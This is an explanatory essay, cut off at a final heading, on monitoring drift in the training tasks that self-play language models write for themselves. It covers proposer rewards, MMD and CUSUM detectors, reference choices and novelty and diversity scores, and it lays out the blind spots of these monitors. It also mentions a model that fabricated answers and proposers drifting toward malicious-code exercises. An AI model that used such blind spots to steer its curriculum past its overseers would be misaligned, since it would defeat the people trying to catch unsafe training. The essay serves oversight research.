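# Monitoring drift in the tasks that self-improving AI systems set for themselves

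## How a model sets its own training tasks

In self-play training, a language model improves by practising on problems it writes itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the term for any training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. The idea is older than language models. Programs for Go and chess reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, but the rules of the game limited what they could practise. A language model that writes its own programming exercises can practise on a far wider range of tasks, and nobody has to decide in advance what those tasks will be.

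In ordinary training, people choose the tasks. The standard method for training reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer against a known one, and an update to the model's weights makes the successful attempts more likely. People collect the problems before training starts, so whoever is responsible for safety can read them, search them for unwanted subjects and remove some. In self-play, the model writes the tasks during the run, and what it writes at step 400 depends on what it learned in the first 399. An overseer (the people responsible for noticing and stopping unsafe training, with whatever tools they use) can approve the procedure beforehand, but has to inspect the tasks as the model writes them.

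The proposer is the model, or the role a model plays, that writes new training tasks; some papers call it the Challenger. The solver attempts those tasks and trains on the outcome. One model can play both roles. The task distribution is the set of probabilities with which the proposer produces each possible task at a given moment. The curriculum is the sequence of tasks on which the solver actually trains, usually after some filtering. The task distribution, the curriculum, or both could move towards tasks that are dangerous, or that people cannot understand, without anyone noticing.

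### One cycle of Absolute Zero Reasoner

Absolute Zero Reasoner came out in May 2025, and many later systems copy its loop or are compared with it. It uses a single language model to propose and solve tasks, and a Python interpreter to check both the tasks and the answers (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Absolute Zero*). Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Suppose the program adds up the two largest numbers in a list, the input is [3, 9, 4] and the output is 13. Hiding the output gives a deduction task, in which the solver works out what the program returns. Hiding the input gives an abduction task, in which the solver finds any list for which the program returns 13. In an induction task, the solver gets several input-output pairs and a short description, and has to write the program.

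A cycle begins when the model, acting as proposer, receives a prompt that names the kind of task. For deduction and abduction, the prompt also includes six earlier tasks drawn at random and an instruction to write something different from them, and the model replies with a program and an input. For induction, the prompt instead includes an earlier program, and the model writes a set of new inputs and the description.

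Python then runs the program to compute the correct output, so the answer key does not depend on the model's opinion. This validation step also rejects programs that crash, return different outputs on two runs, or use forbidden modules, such as those for launching other processes or reading the clock. The module check, which Zhao and colleagues call "program safety", protects the machine that runs the code. The validation step does not check whether a task is good for a model to practise.

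Every task that passes goes into the task buffer, whether or not it earns the proposer any reward. The solver attempts the task eight times, and the proposer's reward depends on the success rate estimated from those attempts. In the separate solving phase, the solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but well-formed answer and −1 for a malformed one. A single update then trains the model on both roles, comparing each reward with the average for the same role and task type. The next cycle starts with six tasks from the enlarged buffer.

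Zhao and colleagues wrote only one task by hand to start the process, a program that returns its input unchanged (an identity function), and they note that the model could have managed without it. After training, the coding version of a 7-billion-parameter model improved its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Results like this are the reason to expect more training of this kind.

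Past tasks shape future ones in several ways. The reward changes the proposer directly, and the buffer changes what the proposer reads before it writes. Because the same weights play both roles, learning to solve also changes how the model proposes. Zhao and colleagues tested the first two separately on their 7-billion-parameter base model. The overall average benchmark score fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when they only prompted the proposer instead of training it, and to 43.8 when they kept training it but replaced the six stored examples with a fixed prompt. These scores do not measure how far the tasks moved, but they suggest that an overseer who examines the reward formula and ignores the buffer would miss the larger influence.

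### What earns the proposer a reward

Write p for the share of the eight attempts that succeed. Absolute Zero's proposer earns 1 − p, except that it earns nothing when p is 0 or 1. (The exception at 1 is redundant, since 1 − 1 is already zero. The one at 0 does the work, because without it an impossible task would earn the most.)

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play on mathematics questions without a program to compute the right answer. It trains two copies of the same base model, one as proposer and one as solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If s is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is twice the smaller of s and 1 − s. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) restates the rule without the factor of two, as min(s, 1 − s). Both versions give the highest reward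 when half the answers match the label.

The table shows the results of both rules for eight attempts. The left-hand column counts correct answers for Absolute Zero and answers in the largest agreeing group for R-Zero.

| Count out of 8 | Absolute Zero: 1 − p | R-Zero as published: 2·min(s, 1 − s) | R-Zero as restated: min(s, 1 − s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
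| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The formula used by Zhao and colleagues gives a task a higher reward the less often the solver succeeds, until every attempt fails and the reward drops to zero. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns 0.5. They write that the highest reward goes to "tasks of moderate difficulty, where the solver occasionally succeeds", but "moderate" understates how hard those tasks are for the solver.

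That drop matters more than it may seem because, with only eight attempts, the number of successes depends partly on luck. If a task's true success rate is p, its average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term removes the reward for cases in which all eight attempts fail. The average reward is 0.13 for a true success rate of 2%, 0.53 for 12.5%, 0.65 for 25% and 0.50 for 50%, with a maximum at about 26%. This pushes the proposer towards tasks that the solver gets right roughly a quarter of the time, which is closer to the paper's description. The maximum depends on the number of attempts, and with 64 per task the same formula would put it at about 6%. An overseer therefore needs to know the number of attempts as well as the reward formula to predict how hard the proposed tasks will tend to be.

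R-Zero's rule also penalizes repetition. The system groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, and subtracts from each question's reward the share of the batch that its group occupies, but never lets the reward fall below zero. With this penalty, the factor of two missing from the restated rule makes a practical difference. If a question has s at one half and its group fills half the batch, its reward is 0.5 under the published rule and zero under the restated one. As Li and colleagues point out, the penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer loses no reward for nearly copying a question from an earlier round.

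The larger difference between the two systems is that Python checks the answers in Absolute Zero, whereas s in R-Zero measures only how often the solver agrees with itself, which it can do while being wrong. If the solver answers a question correctly three times in ten and gives the same wrong answer the other seven times, R-Zero labels the question with the wrong answer. It keeps the question, because its filter retains any question where three to seven of the ten answers match the label, and the solver then earns reward for repeating the mistake. To measure how often labels are wrong, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer samples of 200 questions from three successive rounds, and treated its answers as correct. The labels matched GPT-4o's answers 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

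The same samples show the tasks getting harder. One fixed solver, saved after the first round, scored 59% on the first set of questions, 53% on the second and 47% on the third. With 200 questions in a set, chance would not usually produce a fall of twelve points. When each round's own solver answered that round's questions, the scores were 59%, 51.5% and 50.5%, a fall of 8.5 points. The difference between the two falls is small for samples of this size, but it is in the expected direction. The current solver has had more training, the proposer aims at the limit of what that solver can do, and a filter discards questions that are too easy or too hard. These tend to keep the running success rate steadier than the difficulty of the tasks, so a fixed old solver gives a clearer view of how much the tasks have changed.

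### Two meanings of learnability

Zhao and colleagues give their proposer a learnability reward, which is meant to represent how much the solver will gain from practising a task. They estimate that gain from the solver's success rate. We call this solver learnability.

Most of the theory puts the best success rate at one half. Common training methods, including the GRPO algorithm that R-Zero uses, compare several attempts at the same task, so the solver learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. In groups of eight attempts, all eight have the same result about 34% of the time if the task's true success rate is one in eight, but less than 1% of the time if it is one half. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and is largest at one half. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same optimum from the dynamics of training, and finds that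 progress on a problem slows to almost nothing as its success rate approaches 0 or 1. *SPICE* (2025), which draws its tasks from a collection of documents, rewards its proposer according to a smooth curve that also peaks at one half.

There is also a serious case for rewarding harder tasks. *ANCORA* (2026) considers a reward proportional to p(1 − p), but in its main run it rewards the proposer only when exactly one attempt succeeds. This suits its solver, whose training rule already gives rare successes the most weight. *More* (October 2026) keeps Absolute Zero's formula with eight attempts and explicitly states that lower success rates earn more reward. Researchers have not settled the question, and it matters for oversight because two self-play systems with the same base model and the same kind of task may move toward quite different levels of difficulty if their designers chose different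 reward curves.

Learnability has a second meaning in research on open-ended systems, where the learner is an outside observer. A stream of tasks has observer learnability if an observer who has seen more of its history predicts later tasks better. Neither kind of learnability implies the other. An observer can easily predict an exercise that repeats forever, but the solver soon gains nothing from it. A solver might also gain from every task in a stream whose next task no observer could have predicted, which is the more troubling case for an overseer.

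### Where the method has spread

By late 2026 self-play had moved well beyond short Python puzzles. In software engineering, *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to plant bugs in working code repositories and another to repair them. The bug-planting model is the proposer, and a valid task is a change that makes chosen tests fail while other designated tests still pass. Proposing can be a skill in its own right, and this one could be misused to attack software. The tasks are also often useless for training. In a diagnostic run with four repair attempts per task, the solver failed every attempt on 47 of 63 tasks and passed every attempt on 3, so it could learn from only 13. Liang and colleagues use a stronger, frozen model to demonstrate repairs for some of the rest.

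For agents that use tools and interfaces, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that build their own executable environments and propose tasks from live interfaces. The survey lists errors in those environments and "curriculum collapse" among the new risks.

Other work drops the verifier. *SCOPE* (2026) scores open-ended answers against a rubric and rewards the proposer most when the mean score is one half. *G-Zero* (2026) also applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older proposer reward from R-Zero, but adds a memory of the solver's past errors because questions can grow longer without better targeting the solver's weaknesses.

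Chen and colleagues find that in nearly all the work they survey, an automatic signal drives the improvement, while humans still audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. They add that outsiders can see practice inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish. An audit of outcomes can also reveal a change in the training tasks only after the model has practised them.

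### What an overseer could record

The volume rules out reading everything. With the settings that Zhao and colleagues report, a run of 500 steps asks for 192 proposals at each step, or 96,000 in all, and scoring them takes up to eight solver attempts apiece. R-Zero's proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions per round. But all of this passes through the developer's own machines as text and numbers, and keeping it is cheap next to the training itself. Zhao and colleagues released their logs along with their code and models. A reasonably complete record would hold:

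- The tasks themselves, with the step at which each appeared. Rejected proposals belong in the record too, since they show what the proposer was trying to write. So do the stored examples that were in the prompt, because they make it possible to trace which earlier tasks a new one may descend from.
- The success rate on each task, with the individual answers behind it. Averages hide too much. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that an average reward near one half does not show that the individual questions are near one half: half of them could be trivial and the other half impossible. Where the system has no verifier, the record should say that the figure is agreement or a rubric score.
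- The reasoning text that the model writes while proposing and while solving. Zhao and colleagues found some alarming passages in theirs, from a run on a Llama model, and they also tracked the complexity and diversity of the proposed tasks.
- Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from different points in the run. An overseer can put an old solver to work on new tasks, as Huang and colleagues did, or test whether a later model has become less safe in ways that its tasks do not reveal.

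Before a record like this can be used to monitor drift, someone still has to summarize its 96,000 exercises in a few numbers that would change if the curriculum moved in an unwanted direction.

Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in artificial systems, most often in software, has worked on a related measurement problem for decades. In Tierra, a well-known system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short computer programs copy themselves, mutate, and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites that borrow other programs' copying code appeared without anyone having designed them. Such systems tend to produce a burst of new forms and then settle down, while life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years. To tell whether a system had really stalled, researchers developed measures of how far new forms lie from old ones, how many forms persist and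 for how long, and how much of that persistence chance alone would explain. A self-play curriculum resembles these systems in some respects, since tasks in the buffer influence later tasks and a reward favours some over others. However, no published study appears to have used the artificial-life measures as safety monitors on a language model's curriculum. The measures were also built to detect when a system stops producing new things, whereas an overseer would mostly worry about a system that keeps producing them.

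## What counts as drift in a stream of self-made tasks

Drift is a change in the task distribution during training, relative to a stated reference. The drift at step t is D(Pₜ, R), where Pₜ is the task distribution at step t, R is the reference distribution and D is some distance between distributions. An overseer has to choose the distance, the reference and the representation, meaning the features used to compare tasks. The reference could be fixed, such as the tasks from the first ten steps of the run, or moving, such as the tasks from the previous step.

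An overseer has to estimate Pₜ from the tasks the proposer wrote, because Pₜ covers every task the proposer could have written. The same formula applies to the curriculum, but the result can differ. If a filter discards most tasks on a new subject because the solver always fails them, the proposals will drift well before the curriculum does.

### Four kinds of movement

The table shows how an overseer might sort a coding model's tasks by subject, with invented percentages for a starting point and several later samples. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is the fraction of tasks that would have to change subject to turn one distribution into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in share.

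| Sample | Lists | Strings | Arithmetic | Dates | Network code | Distance from start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Expansion | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Collapse | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Changed proportions | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cycle, halfway | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cycle, complete | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

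In expansion, a new subject appears, in this case code that communicates over a network, while in collapse, old subjects disappear and the tasks are concentrated in the few that remain. Chen and colleagues report that proposers tend to collapse, converging on a narrow range of problems that satisfy the reward. The starting examples may contribute. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that the proposer extends the structure of the tasks it began with, and that early biases in the reward reinforce some directions over others. They add that benchmark scores do not immediately reveal the contraction.

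A change in proportions is easy to overlook because no new subjects appear. If the share of a model's tasks that concern flaws in password checks rises from 2% to 40%, a list of the subjects covered stays the same. Cycling occurs when the tasks move away and then come back. Yu and colleagues expect something like this in open-ended domains, where a proposer without a clear measure of success may swing between trivial and impossible tasks.

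Three different changes in the table have the same distance from the start, so an overseer cannot tell from the distance alone which one happened. The completed cycle has a distance of zero even though 30% of the tasks changed subject and then changed back. Halfway through, the cycle is identical to a lasting change of proportions, and only later samples can distinguish them.

### Conversations that settle into habits

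Chen and colleagues connect the narrowing of tasks to evidence that long conversations between models drift into "topic-independent attractor states". An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from many different starting points. They regard this drift as a pressure that self-made curricula must resist.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models hold 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model in favour and the other against. They call debates between two copies of the same model "self-play", but they did not train the models during the debates. They converted each response into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its content, then subtracted the average for its topic. The debates began in a shared region of the vector space, and each model's debates moved towards a region of their own. The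 same pattern appeared when Ko and Geiping stopped assigning sides and when they ran a selection of the debates with three different random seeds.

The regions correspond partly to style. Another model rated how much the responses commented on the conversation itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku scored 0.331 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.116. When two different models debated, each usually moved towards its partner's region. On average, GPT-4.1 nano covered about two-thirds of the distance and Claude Haiku about a quarter.

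One of the study's scores is weaker evidence of separation between models than it looks. Ko and Geiping divide the mean squared distance between a model's final turns and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final turns. They treat scores above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scores between 1.50 and 4.08. However, the mean squared distance already includes the spread of both models, so the score cannot fall below 1. Two models whose final turns had the same centre and spread would score 2. The repeated runs and the differences in style are better evidence.

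Ko and Geiping subtracted the topic average, so "topic-independent" in their result means that a model settles into the same manner whatever the topic. A debate could settle into that manner and still stay on its subject. Their paper also describes an earlier case in which the subject changed. Anthropic found that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to exchanges of symbols. Other conversations get stuck. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 opening sentences led to repetition within 25 turns, usually with both models copying each other's last message until the end. Some of the conversations that didn't become repetitive drifted off topic.

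These findings apply to training only by analogy, since they involve no changing weights and no self-made tasks. The analogy partly fits Absolute Zero, where earlier tasks return to the proposer's prompt much as one model's message becomes the other's input. But Absolute Zero also has a Python interpreter, which may make a large difference because it supplies information from outside the loop. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models criticized their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of change from round to round fell by 55%, but it rose again after a single verification step in the third round. A curriculum might still drift towards the proposer's habits even if the reward doesn't favor them, so an overseer should not assume that all drift comes from the reward.

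### A test for two samples

With a finite sample, some difference between old tasks and new ones will arise by chance. A two-sample test estimates whether the difference is too large for that. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed one around a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two tasks are. If x and x′ are independent draws from an old distribution P, and y and y′ are independent draws from a new distribution Q, then

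MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average. The formula adds the average similarity among old tasks to the average similarity among new ones, and subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. To estimate it, one averages over the pairs in the two samples and leaves out each task's comparison with itself.

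The simplest kernel gives 1 to two tasks on the same subject and 0 to any other pair. For the collapse in the table, the average similarity is 0.30 among the old tasks, 0.58 among the new ones and 0.37 between old and new, so MMD² is 0.30 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.14. MMD² is also 0.14 for the change of proportions, and it is 0.115 for the expansion. All three averages are worth recording along with MMD², because similarity among the new tasks distinguishes the collapse, where it rises from 0.30 to 0.58, from the change of proportions, where it stays at 0.30.

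Gretton and colleagues show that with some kernels, including the widely used Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Cruder kernels miss some differences. The same-subject kernel, for example, would miss any change within a subject, such as a shift from string exercises to exercises in disguising malicious code. The choice of representation therefore matters at least as much as the choice of test.

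*A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes the usual way to set the alarm threshold, which is to pool the two samples, then repeatedly split the pool at random and recompute MMD. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the value that only 5% of the recomputed results exceed. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that this keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size. The guarantee holds if the data are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that their order carries no information.

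Self-made tasks are unlikely to meet that condition. A proposer that reads six earlier tasks before writing the next one will produce families of related tasks. If 1,000 tasks consist of 100 families of ten near-copies, they carry roughly as much information as 100 independent tasks, but shuffling them individually treats them as 1,000. The threshold is then too low, so the test gives too many false alarms. Shuffling whole families together would help if the record includes which earlier tasks each task was based on.

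MMD also provides a witness function, defined by Gretton and colleagues, which may be more useful to an overseer than the test itself. For any task t, the function is proportional to t's average similarity to the old sample minus its average similarity to the new one. In the expansion example, network code has a value of −0.30, while lists and strings have +0.10. Sorting the tasks by this value puts the ones most typical of the change at one end of the list, so a person can find and read them easily.

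### A running detector

A slow drift can keep every batch of tasks within the normal range. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects it by adding up small excesses over time. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)), with W₀ = 0.

Here Xₙ is the latest observation, and ℓ(x) = log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] compares how probable an observation x is after the change (f₁) and before it (f₀). The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. W stays near zero before the change because ℓ is negative on average, then climbs afterwards because ℓ becomes positive on average.

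If the observations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the change raises their mean from 0 to δ, then ℓ(x) = δ(x − δ/2). Apart from the constant factor δ, summing ℓ(x) is the same as subtracting an allowance of δ/2 from each observation and adding up the results. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends the same allowance. Suppose an overseer tracks the share of network-code tasks at each step, in standard deviations above its early average, and wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation. The allowance is then 0.5. Readings of 0.9, 1.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5 would each look unremarkable, but their running sum after subtracting the allowance is 0.4, 1.3, 1.4, 2.1 and 3.1, which passes a threshold of 3 at the fifth step.

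A lower threshold, b, detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500. Their detector raises an alarm 60 observations after the change with b = 2, but raises a false one at observation 112 with b = 1. Averages are more informative, since a single run depends partly on luck. Under a standard approximation for normal data, raising b from 1 to 2 increases the average wait for a false alarm from about 190 observations to about 1,040, and the average delay in detecting the real change from about 90 to about 250.

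The basic CUSUM assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. Neighbouring steps of self-play share stored examples and nearly the same weights, so their tasks are not independent. There may also be no stable distribution before the change, because the tasks start changing as soon as training begins. On the other hand, specifying f₁ forces an overseer to decide in advance what kind of change to look for. For example, a detector designed to catch an increase in network code will not catch a decrease.

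Repeating a test makes false alarms much more common. A test with a 5% error rate, applied at each of 500 steps, gives 25 false alarms on average even if nothing changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds 50% by the fourteenth step. An overseer could lower the error rate of each test to 0.01%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the run at or below 5%. But a permutation test would then need at least 9,999 shuffles per step to reach a p-value that low, and it would miss more real changes. CUSUM is designed for repeated use, and Xie and colleagues measure its false alarms by the average time until one occurs. Even so, a detector that averages 1,000 steps between false alarms has a roughly 40% chance of giving one in a 500-step run.

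### A fixed or a moving reference

Suppose that the average task moves by 0.1 standard deviations per step, always in the same direction along one feature, and that an alarm goes off when the distance from the reference exceeds 0.5 standard deviations. If the reference is the previous step, the distance is always 0.1 and the alarm never goes off, even though the tasks are ten standard deviations from where they began after 100 steps. If the reference is the starting point, the distance reaches 0.6 at the sixth step, and the alarm goes off then and at every later step.

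Lowering the threshold would not help much when each step is compared with the previous one. With 192 tasks per step, as in Absolute Zero, the averages of two batches from an unchanged distribution typically differ by about 0.10 by chance, which is as large as the real change from one step to the next. Comparing each step with the one ten steps earlier is a compromise. It gives a constant distance of 1.0, so the alarm would go off at every step from the tenth onwards. Any moving reference measures how fast the tasks are changing, so a fixed one is needed to measure how far they have moved overall.

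*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the nearest thing to a tested drift monitor for self-improvement. In the tests, Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 benchmark tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles. The Goal Drift Index combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall distribution of answers. These changes are measured from a fixed reference, the initial model, so that noisy differences between cycles cannot mask a long-term trend. Sahoo and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.44 after a calibration phase in which people labelled examples of drift. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three subjects.

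Those averages are less reassuring than they seem, because the average index stayed below the alarm threshold on the truthfulness tasks even though the model broke the stated constraints 170 times, including 91 fabrications. The paper also reports its results inconsistently, stating in one place that 91.5% of tasks converged and in another that 72.5% did not.

A more basic difference from self-play is that Sahoo and colleagues kept the tasks the same. A large change in the answer to a fixed question is a reason for suspicion, but a model that writes its own questions is supposed to write different ones. Sahoo and colleagues also say that their thresholds need recalibrating for new families of tasks, and a self-made curriculum may produce new families throughout the run.

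### Change in a healthy run

The alarm at the sixth step would go off at the same point for any healthy curriculum moving at the same speed. Developers want a self-made curriculum to change, because a solver soon stops learning from tasks it has mastered. A test whose null hypothesis is "no change" will therefore reject that hypothesis even in a healthy run, so an overseer should ask which direction the tasks have moved.

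The first premise has good support, since R-Zero's questions became harder for a fixed solver from round to round, as its designers intended. But whether a drift test is then certain to reject depends on how the tasks are represented. If healthy training makes the tasks harder without changing their subjects, comparing them by subject will show no drift. An overseer might look for features that stay the same during healthy training and raise an alarm when those change. This works only to the extent that someone can say in advance which features healthy training doesn't change, and that is already a judgement about direction.

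The conclusion also goes a little too far, because the size and timing of a change can be useful even when its direction is unknown. If a curriculum has moved by 0.1 per step for 300 steps and then moves by 0.8 in one, somebody should read the tasks from that step. A curriculum that stops moving may have collapsed or entered a loop. A test for change helps an overseer decide when to read the tasks, and the witness function helps them choose which ones.

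A steady task distribution does not show that training is going well. Chen and colleagues cite a case of training on code in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tasks did not shift. They also describe "frame lock-in", in which a loop remains stable and diverse but works towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. None of the quantities the loop tracks would reveal this.

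A weaker form of the argument still holds. A large distance from the start is close to worthless as an alarm on its own, because it doesn't show whether the new tasks are acceptable. An overseer most needs to know what kind of tasks the model has moved towards, and can't interpret a direction in a 384-dimensional space without reading the tasks that lie along it.

### Comparing a run with earlier runs

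One option is to let the reference change during training. If a developer has trained similar systems before, the overseer can compare the tasks at step t with those at step t of the earlier runs, and raise an alarm only when the new run departs from the pattern they set.

In the example, suppose that earlier healthy runs also moved by 0.1 per step along the same feature. A new run that does the same stays at distance zero from the expected path and raises no alarm. A run that moves by 0.1 per step along an unrelated feature is 0.14t from the expected path after t steps, so it passes the threshold of 0.5 at the fourth step. Comparison with the start would give both runs the same distance and raise an alarm for both at the sixth step. Using an expected path therefore takes direction into account without requiring anyone to list the bad directions in advance.

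It does require earlier runs that resemble the new one. Ko and Geiping's results are mildly encouraging for repeats with the same model, since the debates they repeated ended in comparable regions, but three seeds without any training are weak evidence. Their results and those of Yu and colleagues are discouraging for any change of model. When Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 queries each without examples, the models produced markedly different distributions, and supplying examples shifted the distributions again. Those were single samples from prompted models, not paths through training, but if the starting points differ this much, one model's path is a poor guide to another's.

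Repeated runs of the same model may also spread apart, because a chance difference early in the stored examples influences everything written after it. If each run moves randomly by 0.1 per step around the expected path, the typical distance from that path is 1.0 after 100 steps, and an alarm set at 0.5 would go off in most healthy runs by then. The tolerance has to widen over time, and an overseer needs many runs to know by how much. If the alarm goes off when a new run lies further from the path than every earlier one, it takes 19 comparable earlier runs to bring the false-alarm rate down to 5%, even for a single check. That many runs is affordable for a small research model but not for the largest training runs.

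The earlier runs also have to be free of undesirable drift. If they all drifted towards the same undesirable tasks, the expected path includes that drift, and a new run that repeats it looks normal. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their own method likewise cannot reveal a fault that was present in the baseline. An alternative that needs no history of good runs comes from artificial-life research, where a run is compared with its "neutral shadow", a copy in which chance replaces selection. An expected path is still probably the best reference available to a developer who trains the same model repeatedly with small changes to the recipe, but a new and more capable model has no such path on its first run.

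## Measuring how new and how varied the tasks are

A new model has no earlier runs to compare with, but after a few steps it has its own history. An overseer can measure the novelty of each new task, meaning its distance from earlier tasks, and the diversity of the tasks in one step, meaning how spread out they are. The overseer doesn't have to list good and bad subjects in advance, but does have to choose how to represent the tasks. Evidence from self-play suggests that this choice often matters more than the formula used for either measure.

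### Distance to the nearest earlier tasks

The usual formula for novelty comes from novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley presented in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). An evolutionary algorithm normally breeds from the candidates that do best on some objective. Novelty search ignores the objective and breeds from the candidates that behave least like earlier ones. For example, it rewards a two-legged robot for falling over in a new way. Once the algorithm has used up the ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

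Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define the novelty of an item x as its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)].

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours and d is a distance measure suited to the domain. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of items that were highly novel when they appeared. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) mentions versions that archive a random selection instead. An overseer with a complete record can use every earlier task.

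The choice of k affects what an overseer would catch. Suppose a proposer writes one exercise in disguising malicious code at step 3 and hundreds more at step 300. With k = 1, the later exercises all have a close neighbour from step 3, so their novelty is near zero. With k = 10, nine of the ten nearest neighbours of the first step 300 exercise are on other subjects, so its novelty is high.

Novelty also tends to fall as the archive grows, even if the proposer hasn't changed, because a larger archive is more likely to contain something similar. Doubling the archive would halve the typical distance to the nearest task if tasks were spread evenly along a line, but would reduce it by only about 7% if they were spread evenly in ten dimensions. An overseer can remove this effect by comparing new tasks with a fixed-size random sample of earlier ones.

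Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used the k = 1 version to look for open-ended simulations. Their system, ASAL, turns each frame of a simulation into a vector with CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. It finds the frame's highest similarity to any earlier frame, averages these values over the run, and prefers simulations with a low average. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, reverse the scale in their successor, ASAL++, so that a higher score means more novelty:

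score at time T = 1 − (highest similarity between frame T and any earlier frame).

Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Conway's Game of Life, famous for the variety of patterns it produces, ranked in the top 5%. This suggests the score reflects something people care about, although that group contains about 13,000 rules.

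ASAL++ also has something like a proposer. A second model, Gemma-3, is given a video of the simulation and describes what the simulation should become next, though it doesn't learn from the outcome. Over nine starting prompts, the average score was 0.052 when Gemma-3 was given only its latest description and 0.049 when it was given all its descriptions so far, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

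In a run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 kept repeating "fragment" in the last four of its eight rounds, even though it had access to its earlier proposals and had been told to suggest something significantly different. The score is a poor measure of this kind of repetition because it compares frames within one simulation, not successive proposals. To detect it, an overseer of self-play would have to compare the proposals themselves.

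### Three measures of diversity

Diversity describes how varied a single set of tasks is, regardless of their history. The simplest measure is the average pairwise distance between tasks in the set. Another is the spread around the centroid, which is the average distance from the task vectors to their mean.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, instead estimate how many completely different items would be as varied as the set. For n tasks, they put the similarity of every pair into an n × n table K, with 1 for each task's similarity to itself. They divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how much of the set lies along each independent direction. The score is

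V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

V is 1 if all the tasks are identical and n if no two share anything. If the tasks form unrelated groups of identical tasks, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the tasks, so V is 2 for two equal groups and 8 for eight. The average pairwise distance in a large set is about 0.5 for two equal groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. As Friedman and Dieng point out, the average distance becomes less sensitive as diversity increases, so it would barely change if the variety of an already varied curriculum doubled.

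Yu and colleagues calculated Vendi scores for sets of 1,000 queries collected from prompted models. Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. Prompts that drew on a whole dataset of examples raised the score to 29.1. A score of 12 doesn't necessarily mean that the set contains 12 kinds of query. If every pair among 1,000 queries had a similarity of 0.7, the score would be about 15, even though no two queries would be duplicates. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same similarity function and roughly the same number of tasks.

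### Five tasks, worked through

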